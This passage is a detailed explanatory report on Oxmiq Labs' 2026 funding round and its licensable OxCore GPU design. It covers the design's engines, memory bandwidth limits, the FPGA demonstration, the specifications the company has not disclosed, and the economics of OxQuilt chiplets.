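# Oxmiq's $35 million round and its plan to license a GPU design for custom AI chips

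## What did Oxmiq announce, and what does it sell?

Oxmiq Labs is a start-up in Campbell, California, that designs graphics processing units (GPUs). These chips perform many simple calculations in parallel and do most of the computing for artificial intelligence (AI). Oxmiq plans to license its design to other companies, which would build it into their own AI chips, much as the British company Arm licenses the processor designs in nearly every smartphone. Oxmiq does not make or sell chips itself. Its founder and chief executive is Raja Koduri, a GPU architect who held senior posts at AMD, Apple and Intel.

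On 1 July 2026 the company closed a $35 million Series A, the round of venture capital that usually follows a start-up's seed money. Fundomo, a New York venture firm, and Samsung Catalyst Fund, which invests for Samsung Electronics, led the round. The Taiwanese chip company MediaTek and the venture arm of the manufacturer Pegatron also took part. The company has raised $60 million since it began, according to OXMIQ Labs' announcement, *OXMIQ Raises $35 Million to Scale OxCoreTM Architecture*.

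Koduri told Reuters that Oxmiq will use the money to finish its first batch of designs, release them as a product, and hire more engineers. The designs were therefore unfinished when the round was announced. The analyst Jon Peddie, in *Koduri builds the Arm model for AI GPUs*, counted roughly 45 employees after the round and reported a target of 60 to 70, with a long-term ceiling below 100, because Koduri expects senior engineers with AI tools to do the work of larger teams. Cherney, who wrote the Reuters story, puts the cost of developing one cutting-edge AI chip at hundreds of millions of dollars. Oxmiq's $35 million would not pay for such a chip, but it can pay a small team to design part of one.

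### From 2023 to the Series A

Oxmiq almost certainly began in 2023, though published accounts disagree. Peddie's article on the Series A gives 2025, but Peddie's *Oxmiq Labs enters the GPU market, softly* gives 2023. The company first appeared in public in August 2025, and its launch release, *Re-Architecting the GPU Stack*, refers to two years of development before then.

CRN's *Raja Koduri, Main Driver Of Intel's GPU Efforts, To Leave Company* reported that Koduri planned to start a software company for generative AI in gaming, media and entertainment after leaving Intel at the end of March 2023. That description fits Mihira, a film-technology company he co-founded in 2023 with Shobu Yarlagadda and SS Rajamouli, better than it fits Oxmiq's chip business. By August 2025 he had left Mihira's daily operations to run Oxmiq full-time, which suggests that he worked on Oxmiq only part-time for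 some of its first two years. Oxmiq kept a minority stake in Mihira.

At its public launch, Oxmiq announced $20 million in seed funding from investors including MediaTek and said it had recorded its first software revenue, without giving the amount. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with AM Intelligence Labs, part of an Indian energy group, to advise on the computing systems for a data centre in Uttar Pradesh. The plan was for 1 gigawatt of capacity at first and 2 gigawatts by 2030, though specific projects would depend on definitive agreements. AM Intelligence Labs then invested in Oxmiq's Series A.

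Oxmiq puts its total funding at $60 million, but its $20 million seed round and $35 million Series A add up to $55 million. Its announcements do not explain the other $5 million, so the public record of its financing is incomplete. Peddie also attributes the $60 million to two rounds, then lists the same two figures. The seed round may have grown after August 2025, or the company may have raised money in another form without announcing it.

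Oxmiq did not publish a valuation. The Next Web's *Raja Koduri's Oxmiq raises $35m to rent out AI chip design* points out that the company also did not specify what stake the new investors took or what revenue, if any, it earns from licences. The valuation would be $350 million if the $35 million bought a tenth of the company, and about $105 million if it bought a third. The July announcement mentions revenue from "customer engagements" but gives no amount, and it names no company that has licensed the GPU design.

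### What a GPU does, and why AI uses it

A central processing unit (CPU), the main processor in an ordinary computer, has a fairly small number of cores, each good at running a long list of varied instructions quickly. A GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units, and large groups of them carry out the same instruction at once on different numbers. Engineers developed this arrangement for drawing images, where a computer can mostly calculate each pixel's colour without waiting for the others.

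Neural networks use the same sort of arithmetic. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. The model takes a list of numbers that represents a piece of text and multiplies it by large tables of stored numbers, called weights. If the list has 4,096 numbers and the table has 4,096 rows and columns, the result is a new list of 4,096 numbers, each the sum of 4,096 products. That takes about 16.8 million multiplications. No entry in the new list depends on any other, so a GPU can compute many of them at once. Recent GPUs for AI also contain tensor units, which are circuits built to multiply small blocks of numbers faster than the general-purpose units can.

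Developers use these chips for two jobs, training and inference. Training sets a model's weights by running it on enormous amounts of data and adjusting the weights after each batch. Inference, the job Oxmiq mainly talks about, is running the finished model to produce output. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and it normally writes them one after another. If a model has 70 billion weights and uses all of them for every token, each token takes about 140 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight.

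Fetching the weights from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic. At one byte per weight, the chip has to move 70 gigabytes for each pass through the model, so a memory system that delivers 3.5 terabytes a second allows at most 50 passes a second, however fast the arithmetic units are. Operators partly offset this limit by serving many users in each pass, so that one reading of the weights yields many tokens, but moving data still takes much of the time and electricity in inference. This is why Oxmiq is interested in near-memory compute, which places the calculating units close to the memory they read, and why it uses the slogan "electron-to-token". Peddie explains the slogan as a focus on what a unit of AI output costs to generate from a given supply of electricity, whereas most AI chip companies optimise for raw calculating speed.

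OXMIQ Labs offers a GPU-style processor for AI. In its launch release, the company argued for GPUs over fixed-function accelerators, chips that handle only specific tasks, because text, audio, video and 3D scenes need a more flexible processor. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Legendary GPU architect Raja Koduri's new startup leverages RISC-V*, the design at launch lacked much of what a graphics card needs, including texture units, ray-tracing hardware and the circuits that drive a display. A licensee who wanted to use it for graphics would have to add those parts.

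### The stages of making a chip

Chip designers start with the architecture: which calculating units the chip will have and how many, which instructions they run, and how they access memory. Before the design has any physical shape, engineers write the architecture as a logical description in a language that resembles program code. The description specifies what each circuit stores and passes on at every tick of the chip's clock.

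Verification overlaps with writing the design and often takes more effort. Engineers simulate the design on a very large number of test cases and compare the results with what the architecture requires. They may also load it onto an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip that can be reconfigured to use another chip's logic, to run real software on the design before it is manufactured. An FPGA is much slower than a purpose-built chip with the same logic. A demonstration on one is decent evidence that the logic works, but it doesn't reliably show final speed or power use. OxCore, Oxmiq's GPU design, had reached the FPGA stage by July 2026.

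Physical design turns the logic into a layout. Software translates the description into elementary circuits. Engineers then arrange these on the chip (billions of transistors, for a large AI processor), route the wires between them, and check that signals arrive on time and that heat and power stay within limits. Each foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs, has its own rules for each generation of its manufacturing process, so a layout made for one process can't be used for another without changes.

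Tape-out is when the customer sends the finished layout to the foundry. The foundry uses it to make masks, patterned plates through which light prints the circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. Fabrication then takes months. If an error turns up afterwards, the customer may have to pay for new masks and wait for another fabrication run, which is why so much checking is done before tape-out. The last step is packaging, in which the foundry or a contractor cuts the wafer into chips, mounts each one on a base that connects it to the rest of the system, often with memory beside it, and tests the result. Packaging is a substantial engineering job in itself for processors made of chiplets, small chips that work together in one package as a single processor.

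An IP (intellectual property) core is a reusable design for one block of a chip, and it enters this sequence near the beginning. The licensor has already settled the block's architecture, written its logical description and tested it, and the customer builds the block into a larger chip. Licensors deliver either a soft core, which is the logical description and which the customer can lay out for any foundry, or a hard core, which is a finished layout for one particular process. Oxmiq's announcements do not specify the form, but a soft core is more likely because the company promises a free choice of foundry. On that assumption, the work divides roughly as follows.

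| Stage | What the licensor of a soft core supplies | What the customer still does |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The internal design of the core | Decides how many cores to use, which memory, and what else goes on the chip |
| Logical description | Finished code for the core | Writes or licenses the other blocks and connects them |
| Verification | Tests of the core by itself | Tests the whole chip with the core inside it |
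| Physical design | Guidance, perhaps a sample layout | Produces the layout for the chosen foundry |
| Tape-out and fabrication | Nothing | Pays for masks and wafers, and bears the risk of errors |
| Packaging | Usually nothing | Arranges assembly and testing |

Oxmiq departs from this pattern by also offering tools for planning the package and supplying software to run on the finished chip. Even so, much of the work is left to the customer. Peddie says silicon customers need, among other things, validated routes through physical design, memory interfaces, packaging methods for chiplets, firmware (the low-level software that operates a chip) and links to the programs that serve AI models. Peddie adds that Oxmiq still lacks production silicon.

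The central promise of the July announcement is that customers can build custom AI chips "without a full chip program". That is reasonable if it means that a customer can skip inventing and testing the most complicated block, but the customer still has a chip project to run. In its August 2025 release, Oxmiq presented it as an advantage that it avoids the capital other chip start-ups spend on design tools and tape-outs. This does save Oxmiq money, but a chip containing OxCore still needs a tape-out, and under a licence the licensee or whoever finances it pays for that.

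### Three ways to get AI processors

A company that wants computing power for AI can buy merchant GPUs, which are finished chips sold to anyone, such as Nvidia's. They work on delivery and come with mature software. But the buyer pays the seller's profit margin, accepts the seller's balance of computing power and memory, and waits when supply is short. Merchant GPUs are still the sensible choice for most buyers, who need working processors soon and in quantities too small to justify the cost of designing a chip.

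The largest buyers can instead commission a custom chip to fit their own models and data centres. SiliconANGLE's *Raja Koduri's Oxmiq Labs raises $35M to lower the design cost* (2026) names Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek as the specialist firms that help buyers do this, and Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI among the companies they have helped. The work takes several years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars for an advanced design. The chip may also arrive late, or AI models may have changed by the time it arrives.

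Peddie presents a licensed core as a third option between these two. The customer would pay for a ready-made GPU design, usually through an upfront fee and then a royalty on each chip sold that contains it. Oxmiq has published neither its fees nor its royalty rates. The idea would clearly appeal to a company that is too small to design a GPU from scratch but large enough to object to Nvidia's prices.

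A company that licenses OxCore still has to make a custom chip and arrange its tape-out, foundry and packaging, so calling this a third option is a little generous. It is fairer to compare custom chips whose owners designed the compute core with those whose owners licensed it. Chip designers have long licensed some blocks, such as Arm processor cores, and designed others themselves. Oxmiq wants to extend this practice to the compute core, which AI chip companies have tended to regard as their own contribution.

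Koduri told Reuters that Oxmiq will also go beyond licensing and enter the custom chip market, competing with Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek. That would make Oxmiq a rival of one of its own investors. Custom chip work takes more staff on each project than licensing and brings more responsibility for the finished chip, so a company that means to stay below 100 people would probably need partners to do much of it. The reports of the interview include no date for the move and no customer names.

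### The four products

The July announcement lists four products, two of hardware design and two of software.

- OxCore is the licensable GPU core, which combines a GPU engine, a tensor engine and a CPU-like engine that coordinates the work.
- OxQuilt is a system for combining chiplets and memory in one package, with tools for choosing the parts.
- OxPython is software meant to run programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, on other companies' hardware without changes to the code.
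- OxCapsule is a software layer that distributes work across different kinds of processor.

Peddie describes a fifth, OxFactory, which would extend what OxCapsule does to a whole data centre. Oxmiq did not include it in its July list.

The two software products do not depend on the two hardware ones. Oxmiq planned from the start to release OxPython first on processors from Tenstorrent, another AI chip company, and Tom's Hardware judged at the launch that software might become the core of the business. Oxmiq reported its first software revenue, which was also its first revenue of any kind, in August 2025, almost a year before it raised the money to finish its first batch of designs. In its partnership with AM Intelligence Labs, Oxmiq provides engineering advice on a data centre whose operator plans to bring its first capacity online by the end of 2027. According to the March release, that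 work includes selecting accelerators, but the release does not commit the project to OxCore.

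## How does OxCore work, and what has been shown of it?

Oxmiq Labs' July 2026 release, *OXMIQ Raises $35 Million to Scale OxCore Architecture*, gives the fullest official description of OxCore's GPU engine, tensor engine and CPU-like orchestration engine, in a single paragraph. Oxmiq has published no technical manual. But engineers know all three kinds of engine well from other companies' chips, and OxCore's probably work in broadly the same way.

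### The GPU engine

A GPU program describes what to do with one piece of data, and the GPU runs many copies of the program, called threads, at once. To add two lists of 1,024 numbers, a programmer writes the instructions for adding one pair. The GPU then starts 1,024 threads, and each adds the pair at its own position in the lists.

A GPU bundles threads into groups, 32 at a time on Nvidia's chips. One control unit reads each instruction once and issues it to the whole group. This is called SIMT, for "single instruction, multiple threads". Sharing control circuits leaves more of the chip free for arithmetic than giving every thread its own.

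A GPU works inefficiently when threads in a group need to do different things. Suppose 20 threads take one branch of a program and 12 take another, and each branch is ten steps long. The hardware runs the first branch while 12 threads sit idle, then the second while the other 20 sit idle. The group takes 20 steps instead of ten and wastes half its arithmetic capacity. Matrix arithmetic has few such branches, which is one reason GPUs suit neural networks.

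GPUs also keep many groups in reserve. A number can take hundreds of clock ticks to arrive from memory, and in that time the control unit switches to another group whose data is ready. This hides the delay but doesn't increase how much data memory can deliver each second.

Koduri told EE Times in August 2025 that OxCore follows the programming model shared by Nvidia's CUDA and its AMD and Intel equivalents, and that its built-in SIMT hardware makes it a GPU. A forum member, marees, reproduced much of the interview in *Raja Koduri Unveils OxMiq*. Oxmiq's July release calls the engine "CUDA-compatible", which most likely refers to this shared model. The term doesn't necessarily mean that OxCore can run the machine code Nvidia's tools produce, and running existing CUDA programs depends heavily on software. Thread group size also matters, because some CUDA programs assume groups of 32.

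### The tensor engine

A common design for a tensor engine is a grid of small units, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. For example, a grid of two rows and two columns can multiply a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

The first matrix enters from the left, each of its rows feeding one row of the grid. The second enters from the top, each of its columns feeding one column. At every clock tick, a unit multiplies the two numbers that have just arrived, adds the product to its total, and passes one number to the right and the other down. The second row and second column start one tick late so that the correct numbers meet.

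| Clock tick | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | waiting | waiting | waiting |
| 2 | 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 3 × 5 = 15 | waiting |
| 3 | finished | 6 + 2 × 8 = 22 | 15 + 4 × 7 = 43 | 3 × 6 = 18 |
| 4 | finished | finished | finished | 18 + 4 × 8 = 50 |

The answer, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), stays in the grid. The calculation has eight multiplications, which would need 16 reads from memory if each one read its two numbers separately. The grid needs only eight reads because neighbouring units pass numbers to each other. Larger grids save more. A grid with 128 rows and columns uses each number in 128 multiplications after reading it once.

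Engineers call this grid a systolic array, and Google uses such arrays in its AI chips. Nvidia's tensor cores are instead smaller units that take blocks of numbers from the GPU's own registers, multiply several pairs at once and add up the products immediately. Peddie describes OxCore's engine as "Google-like" but labels it "tensor cores" in a diagram caption, so it isn't clear which approach Oxmiq chose.

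A large array is very efficient on large matrices, but most of it can sit idle when one matrix has a single row, as happens when a language model writes for one user. Smaller units fit more naturally into a GPU's thread groups. *Accelerating AI on RISC-V with the Vortex GPGPU Tensor Core Extension* (2026), a talk on the open-source Vortex GPU, compares the two approaches and presents a multiply-and-add-up unit that handles several number formats. The format matters a good deal for inference because storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the weight data the chip has to fetch.

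### The orchestration engine

Peddie considers the orchestration engine the part of OxCore most worth attention. It would coordinate model runs, tool calls, the movement of data in memory, scheduling and the distribution of work. It is intended for AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in several steps and calls other software to do so.

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent why sales fell last month. The model writes a database query and pauses. A processor has to recognise the query and send it to the database. Meanwhile, it should give the GPU and tensor engines to another user and decide whether to keep the first user's conversation in fast memory or move it to cheaper memory. When the figures come back, the processor converts them into tokens, restores the conversation and restarts the model, which may then write another query. In most AI servers, a separate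 CPU does this work and sends commands to the GPU over a link. Oxmiq would put at least some of this work inside the core.

The time saved on the tool call would be tiny. If a round trip over the link takes 10 microseconds and the database takes 200 milliseconds, removing the link saves 0.005% of the wait. The gain is probably larger during the model run, when the CPU has to start a long series of small GPU programs, called kernels. For example, if one token needs 400 kernels and the GPU waits 5 microseconds for each to start, that adds 2 milliseconds per token. This delay would be worth removing, but programmers can already avoid much of it by recording a sequence of kernels and launching them all at once.

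Tools such as databases and web browsers also need a full operating system and plenty of memory, so a large system built on OxCore would probably still have ordinary CPUs. Arm (2026) argues that agents shift more work to the CPU, including running code, coordinating services and keeping accelerators supplied. Arm sells CPU designs, so it benefits from that conclusion, but the agent in the shop example does need all of those jobs done.

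Oxmiq overstates OxCore's novelty by presenting it as combining functions that companies typically split across three chips. Nvidia has put tensor units on the same chip as its GPU cores since 2017, and AMD's MI300A, launched in 2023, has CPU and GPU chiplets in one package. X-Silicon (2024), a San Diego start-up, announced a single RISC-V core that merges a CPU with a GPU. Licensing CPU, GPU and tensor engines as one block for AI chips of any size would be more unusual.

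Combining engines also has a drawback. Rastegari, an engineer who previously worked at Meta and now promotes FPGAs for AI, argues in All About Circuits that a more general chip is less efficient because it needs extra silicon to cover different workloads. If every OxCore contains a CPU, a chip with 1,000 cores contains 1,000 CPUs, and many would be mostly idle during plain matrix multiplication. Oxmiq described the core in 2025 as modular and customisable, so licensees may be able to change the proportions.

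### Why the distance to memory matters

The potential benefit of near-memory compute depends on how the chip is used. One hypothetical example is a chip that can perform 1,000 trillion operations and read 4 terabytes from memory each second, running a model with 70 gigabytes of weights.

Memory limits the chip to at most about 57 tokens a second for one user, so doubling its arithmetic capacity would not increase its speed. At 140 billion operations per token, the chip performs about 8 trillion operations a second, or 0.8% of its capacity.

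The same chip produces more tokens in total when it serves many users from each reading of the weights. With 64 users, it produces about 3,660 tokens a second and uses half its arithmetic capacity. At 125 users, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, and the chip reaches its ceiling of about 7,140 tokens a second, which still gives each user 57. Adding users beyond that point slows each one down without raising the total.

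This is too optimistic for long conversations. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed in a key-value (KV) cache and reads them back for each new token. Users share the weights but not these caches, according to slides published by Stanford (2026). The table adds a 2-gigabyte cache per user to the same illustrative chip.

| Users | Data read per step | Tokens a second per user | Tokens a second in total | Arithmetic capacity used |
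|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 GB | 56 | 56 | 0.8% |
| 64 | 198 GB | 20 | 1,293 | 18% |
| 125 | 320 GB | 12.5 | 1,563 | 22% |

The total can't exceed 2,000 tokens a second, however many users the operator adds, because each token now requires reading at least 2 gigabytes from memory. Over 70% of the arithmetic capacity stays idle. So an operator can use a chip fully by batching short conversations, but memory again limits output when conversations are long, as in most agent sessions.

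Computing power triples every two years while the bandwidth of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) only doubles, according to a slide from the memory maker Micron reported by the newsletter Fireside Alpha (2026). Most large AI chips use HBM, which consists of stacked memory chips placed next to the processor. At those rates, the number of users needed to keep a chip's arithmetic units busy rises by half every two years.

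Moving data also uses a lot of energy. Mark Horowitz of Stanford University gave widely cited estimates in a 2014 conference paper, *Computing's Energy Problem*. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers took about 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Reading 64 bits took about 10 picojoules from a small memory on the same chip and 1,300 to 2,600 from a separate memory chip. Per 32-bit number, reading from the separate chip therefore used roughly 175 to 350 times as much energy as the multiplication. Horowitz's figures are for ordinary memory and a manufacturing process that was already old. HBM uses much less energy per bit, so the exact ratio doesn't apply to a 2026 chip, but designers still have a reason to shorten the distance data travels.

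Designers can bring memory closer to the processor in several ways. According to Fortune (2024), the start-up Fractile stores data directly beside the transistors that do the arithmetic, whereas GPUs usually fetch it from separate chips of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM). Oxmiq's plan is known mainly from one diagram. PC Gamer's *Ex-Intel and AMD graphics chief Raja Koduri promises a RISC-V based IP* describes it as showing OxCores stacked on a slice of either DRAM, which is roomy but fairly slow, or static memory (SRAM), which is fast but small.

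SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes SRAM as extremely fast but able to hold little data for the space it takes up. If a chip had room for 500 megabytes of it, the 70-gigabyte model would need 140 chips. DRAM holds far more, but a processor stacked on it heats it, and hot DRAM loses data faster, so it must be refreshed more often.

If stacking doubled the bandwidth of the illustrative chip to 8 terabytes a second, a single user would get about 114 tokens a second. The 64 users with long conversations would get about 40 each instead of 20. An operator already running 125 short conversations would gain almost nothing, because the chip's arithmetic speed is the limit in that case. Near-memory compute could therefore be valuable for the agents Oxmiq talks about, but much less so for other work. How much OxCore would gain depends on its bandwidth, which Oxmiq hasn't published.

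### How the description changed between 2025 and 2026

Oxmiq described OxCore rather differently at its launch.

| Subject | August 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main parts | Scalar, vector and tensor engines | GPU, tensor and orchestration engines |
| Instruction set | RISC-V | Not mentioned |
| Agents | "Nano-agents" in the silicon | An engine that coordinates workloads and agents |
| Memory | Near-memory and in-memory computing | Near-memory compute |
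| Python | "Native Python acceleration" in the core | OxPython, a software product |
| Light | "Light transport" | Possible later use of silicon photonics, which carries data as light |
| Graphics | "Next-generation graphics" | Not mentioned |

Some of this may be renaming. A vector unit applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, which is close to what a GPU does with a thread group. A scalar unit works on one number at a time, as a CPU does, so the scalar engine of 2025 could easily be the orchestration engine of 2026. Oxmiq hasn't explained how the two lists relate.

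RISC-V is an instruction set, the list of basic commands that a processor understands. Anyone may build a processor for it without paying a licence fee, and designers may add their own commands. Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that OxCore was based on RISC-V, while Koduri only hinted to EE Times that the design would use RISC-V cores. RISC-V would be a conventional choice. Tenstorrent's Blackhole chip, for example, contains 768 RISC-V cores, according to RISC-V International, which maintains the standard.

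RISC-V gives Oxmiq a ready set of CPU and vector instructions, along with compilers and operating systems that already support them. It doesn't include a GPU, so Oxmiq would have to design the SIMT hardware itself. Using RISC-V also doesn't make OxCore open source, since a company can keep a RISC-V processor's circuit design secret. In the July release, Koduri calls OxCore "a licensable core with an open architecture" but doesn't specify which parts are open. The release doesn't mention RISC-V, but this is weak evidence that Oxmiq dropped it, since a short funding announcement can easily leave out the instruction set.

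The nano-agents are harder to explain. Koduri told EE Times that software could one day give OxCore an equation, the location of the data and the algorithm to run, all in plain English, and the hardware would carry out the request. Koduri had been thinking about this since a 2020 conference talk on letting software address hardware at a higher level. But plain English is often ambiguous and a processor needs exact instructions, so something would have to translate the request and check the translation. Oxmiq hasn't explained what would do this. By July 2026 the company was using "agents" in the ordinary sense of AI programs that carry out tasks, and the announcement no longer mentioned nano-agents.

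Oxmiq also stopped mentioning in-memory computing, which goes further than near-memory compute because the memory cells themselves do part of the calculation. That usually requires specially designed memory circuits, which would be difficult to combine with Oxmiq's promise that customers can choose their own factory and memory. This may explain the omission, though the company has given no reason.

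Graphics is the only area where outside reporting lists specific missing parts. Tom's Hardware found that the 2025 design lacked render back ends, which combine finished pixels and write them to memory, as well as the texture units, ray-tracing hardware and display circuits already mentioned.

Koduri told EE Times that Oxmiq would offer variants with more or less graphics capability, including pixel rendering, depending on demand. AI inference hardly needs the missing graphics parts, and leaving them out saves space. Their absence matters more for the launch claim that one core would serve text, video and 3D scenes.

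PC Gamer's reviewer complained that the 2025 announcement was so full of buzzwords that it took a dozen readings to see how Oxmiq differed from other chip start-ups. The reviewer also called its one diagram "pretty vague" and said Oxmiq had revealed almost nothing about OxCore. The complaint was fair, and the July 2026 release only partly resolves the problem. "Three engines" is much clearer than "nano agents in silicon", but the release still gives no performance figure for OxCore.

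### What the FPGA demonstration proves

In July 2026 Oxmiq was offering live demonstrations of OxCore on an FPGA. *Raja Koduris Firma*, a report by Rißka for the German site ComputerBase, described this as a simulation on FPGAs. An FPGA demonstration is stronger evidence than a software simulation because the core's logic runs in real circuits, though not those of a finished chip.

An FPGA runs a design much faster than a software simulation can. A simulation of a large design might manage 1,000 clock ticks a second, so a program that needs a billion ticks would take over 11 days. An FPGA running at 100 megahertz would finish it in 10 seconds. Engineers can therefore run longer tests and find faults that short simulated ones miss. A working demonstration means that Oxmiq has written the logic for at least part of OxCore and that it runs some software correctly. Peddie similarly sees it as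 evidence that the architecture and software have moved beyond concept, but not of how production chips would perform.

The demonstration gives little idea of the final chip's speed. Designs on FPGAs usually run at tens or a few hundred megahertz, and large GPUs at well over a thousand. Oxmiq could count the clock cycles a calculation takes and estimate how long they would take at the expected clock speed, but this would make memory look too fast. A memory access that takes 100 nanoseconds lasts 10 cycles on a 100-megahertz FPGA and 200 on a 2-gigahertz chip. Engineers can correct for this by adding artificial delays, though Oxmiq hasn't reported doing so.

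OxCore's power use and area are also hard to judge from the demonstration, because an FPGA builds every circuit from general-purpose blocks and switchable wiring, which use far more space and energy than circuits made for one purpose. The demonstration doesn't show whether OxCore can be manufactured well either, since that depends on the physical design for a particular foundry's process.

An FPGA can't test the main benefit of near-memory compute either. That benefit comes from placing arithmetic physically close to memory, and the FPGA's maker has already fixed the distance between them. Oxmiq can use an FPGA to show that the logic for controlling nearby memory works, but showing that near-memory compute saves energy would take a detailed physical model or, better, a test chip, and Oxmiq has announced neither.

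OxCore also appears to be behind schedule. In August 2025 Oxmiq planned to license it by the first half of 2026, according to AllMind AI's *Koduri Unveils GPU Hardware IP and Software Startup*, a summary of the EE Times article. On 1 July 2026 Koduri was still raising money to finish the first designs. A delay of a few months is ordinary in chip design and doesn't count for much against the company.

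### What Oxmiq has not published

Oxmiq's most detailed technical disclosure since July was about memory. In August 2026, Anurag Agrawal of Oxmiq and Radhakrishna Giduthuri of Praxmati gave a talk on high-bandwidth flash, a proposed memory that stacks the kind of chips found in solid-state drives. The talk was part of a memory tutorial at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processor design (Hot Chips, 2026). Nvidia, AMD and Intel gave all the talks in the GPU session.

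The speakers simulated a rack of 72 GPUs running Kimi-K2, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. For the same cost and power, replacing HBM with flash raised the rack's memory from 20.7 to 294.9 terabytes but cut its bandwidth from 1,584 to 922 terabytes a second, according to TrendForce's *HBF Promises Massive Capacity but Could Reportedly Cost More Than HBM* (2026). They concluded that flash is worth using only for work that needs little bandwidth, such as running a very large model for few users at a time. ServeTheHome's *Oxmiq Labs HBF in AI Compute at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) praised the talk as more candid than most promotion of the technology.

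The talk is decent evidence that Oxmiq's engineers understand the economics of inference, but it provides little information about their own processor. The simulated GPU had 288 gigabytes of HBM delivering 22 terabytes a second, the figures Nvidia has given for its Rubin GPU. The published reports of the talk contain no OxCore specifications. Hot Chips (2026) plans to make the slides free to everyone in mid-December 2026.

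As of early December 2026, Oxmiq appears not to have published any of the following for OxCore:

- operations per second, in any number format
- clock speed, and the manufacturing process it assumes
- the area and power consumption of one core
- the size of a thread group and the number of arithmetic units in the GPU engine
- the type and size of the tensor engine, and the number formats it accepts
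- the instruction set of the orchestration engine, and whether it can run a full operating system
- the amount of memory in or beside each core, and its bandwidth
- the graphics functions available as options
- the number of cores on the FPGA, its clock speed and the programs it has run
- results on any standard AI benchmark

Prospective customers may have seen many of these figures, since licensors of chip designs often share them under confidentiality agreements. The most useful figures for Oxmiq to publish would be the bandwidth and power of a single core. Outsiders could then redo the token calculation for OxCore itself and compare the result with a GPU already on sale.

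## Can customers choose their own memory, factory and packaging?

Oxmiq Labs argues that most AI chip designs work with only one foundry and one type of memory. It says OxQuilt, its system for combining chiplets and memory in one package, "adapts to any supply chain". OxQuilt's configuration tools would let a customer choose the manufacturing process, memory, links between chiplets and packaging method. Peddie compares this to a system integrator assembling a computer from parts, and thinks OxQuilt may be the most underappreciated product in the announcement.

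There is less evidence for OxQuilt than for OxCore. The July release offers live demonstrations of OxCore and OxPython but not of OxQuilt, which SiliconANGLE described as still in development. The release also doesn't name any foundry, memory type or link standard that the tools support.

### An edge device and a data centre

Tom's Hardware listed three kinds of OxQuilt module in 2025: compute, memory and interconnect cluster bridges. The compute cluster bridges probably contain the OxCores. A customer would combine the modules in different numbers for different jobs.

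A small edge device, such as a home assistant that runs a language model without an internet connection, might need one compute module and one or two interconnect modules. This example from Tom's Hardware has no memory module, so the chip would have to keep its data in its own SRAM or use the device's ordinary memory. If the ordinary memory delivers 100 gigabytes a second and the model has 8 billion weights of 4 bits each, the chip must read 4 gigabytes of weights for each token. That limits it to 25 tokens a second, which is fast enough for a conversation.

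A data-centre processor would need many more modules, perhaps four compute chiplets of 2 square centimetres each, memory modules for eight stacks of HBM, and interconnect modules to link it to other packages. Eight stacks of 36 gigabytes hold 288 gigabytes, as much as Nvidia's Rubin GPU. At Rubin's memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second, a model with 70 gigabytes of weights could produce at most about 314 tokens a second for one user. Packages on this scale are realistic, since Broadcom offers a platform that combines more than 60 square centimetres of silicon with up to 12 HBM stacks, according to TechPowerUp.

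Chiplets also let a designer mix different kinds of compute in one package. Reading a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, but writing the answer mostly takes memory bandwidth. *LaMoSys3.5D* (2025), a research design, therefore puts chiplets with extra arithmetic units for prompts beside chiplets with extra memory for answers. OxQuilt could in principle support this arrangement, but Oxmiq hasn't announced a design that uses it.

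### Why small dies waste less silicon

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Specks of dust and other defects are scattered across the wafer more or less at random, so a larger die is more likely to have one. If a process leaves D defects per square centimetre, a die of A square centimetres has A × D defects on average. The chance that it has none, which engineers call the yield, is Y = exp(−A × D).

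The table compares one large die with four small ones of the same total area, at 0.1 defects per square centimetre.

| | One 8 cm² die | Four 2 cm² dies |
|---|---|---|
| Average defects per die | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of dies that work | 45% | 82% |
| Silicon used per working processor | 17.8 cm² | 9.8 cm² |

The small dies save 45% of the silicon because a defect ruins 2 square centimetres instead of 8. The saving shrinks as the process improves, falling to 26% at 0.05 defects per square centimetre.

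Splitting a small chip has very little benefit. A 1 cm² die yields about 90%, and making it as two halves would save 5% of the silicon, but the circuits linking them could easily use that up. An edge customer would therefore probably prefer a single die. Tom's Hardware noted in 2025 that Oxmiq didn't disclose whether OxQuilt can produce one.

The formula also underestimates how many large dies are usable, because it treats any die with a defect as worthless. AI processors contain many identical cores, and manufacturers routinely switch off the faulty ones and sell the chip with the rest working.

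### What chiplets add to the bill

Chiplets need circuits to communicate with each other. If these circuits add 10% to the area of each small die, the silicon per processor rises from 9.8 to 11.0 square centimetres.

Testing is also harder, because a manufacturer has to find the faulty dies before joining them (the known-good-die problem). If 1% of the dies that pass their tests are faulty, 3.9% of four-chiplet packages will fail, and the silicon per working processor rises to 11.4 square centimetres. Assembly ruins a few more packages. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, gives a yield above 98% for CoWoS, the packaging method that TSMC, the largest foundry, uses for most big AI processors. A 2% loss at this stage brings the total to about 11.6 square centimetres.

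That is still 35% less silicon than the single large die needs, so the basic case for chiplets still holds. But one bad chiplet found after assembly can ruin the three good ones and all the memory beside them. If the HBM in each package costs $10,000, a 3.9% failure rate wastes about $400 of memory for every good processor.

Links between chiplets also use energy. At half a picojoule per bit, a reasonable target for a short link, moving 10 terabytes a second takes 40 watts. Wires within a single die would need less.

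### The links between chiplets

Ordinary on-chip circuits are too weak to drive a signal across a package, and the circuits that connect separate chips on a board are too big and run too hot, as Byrne explains in *Blue Cheetah Connects Chiplets*. Chiplets therefore need their own link circuits, and two open standards describe how these should work.

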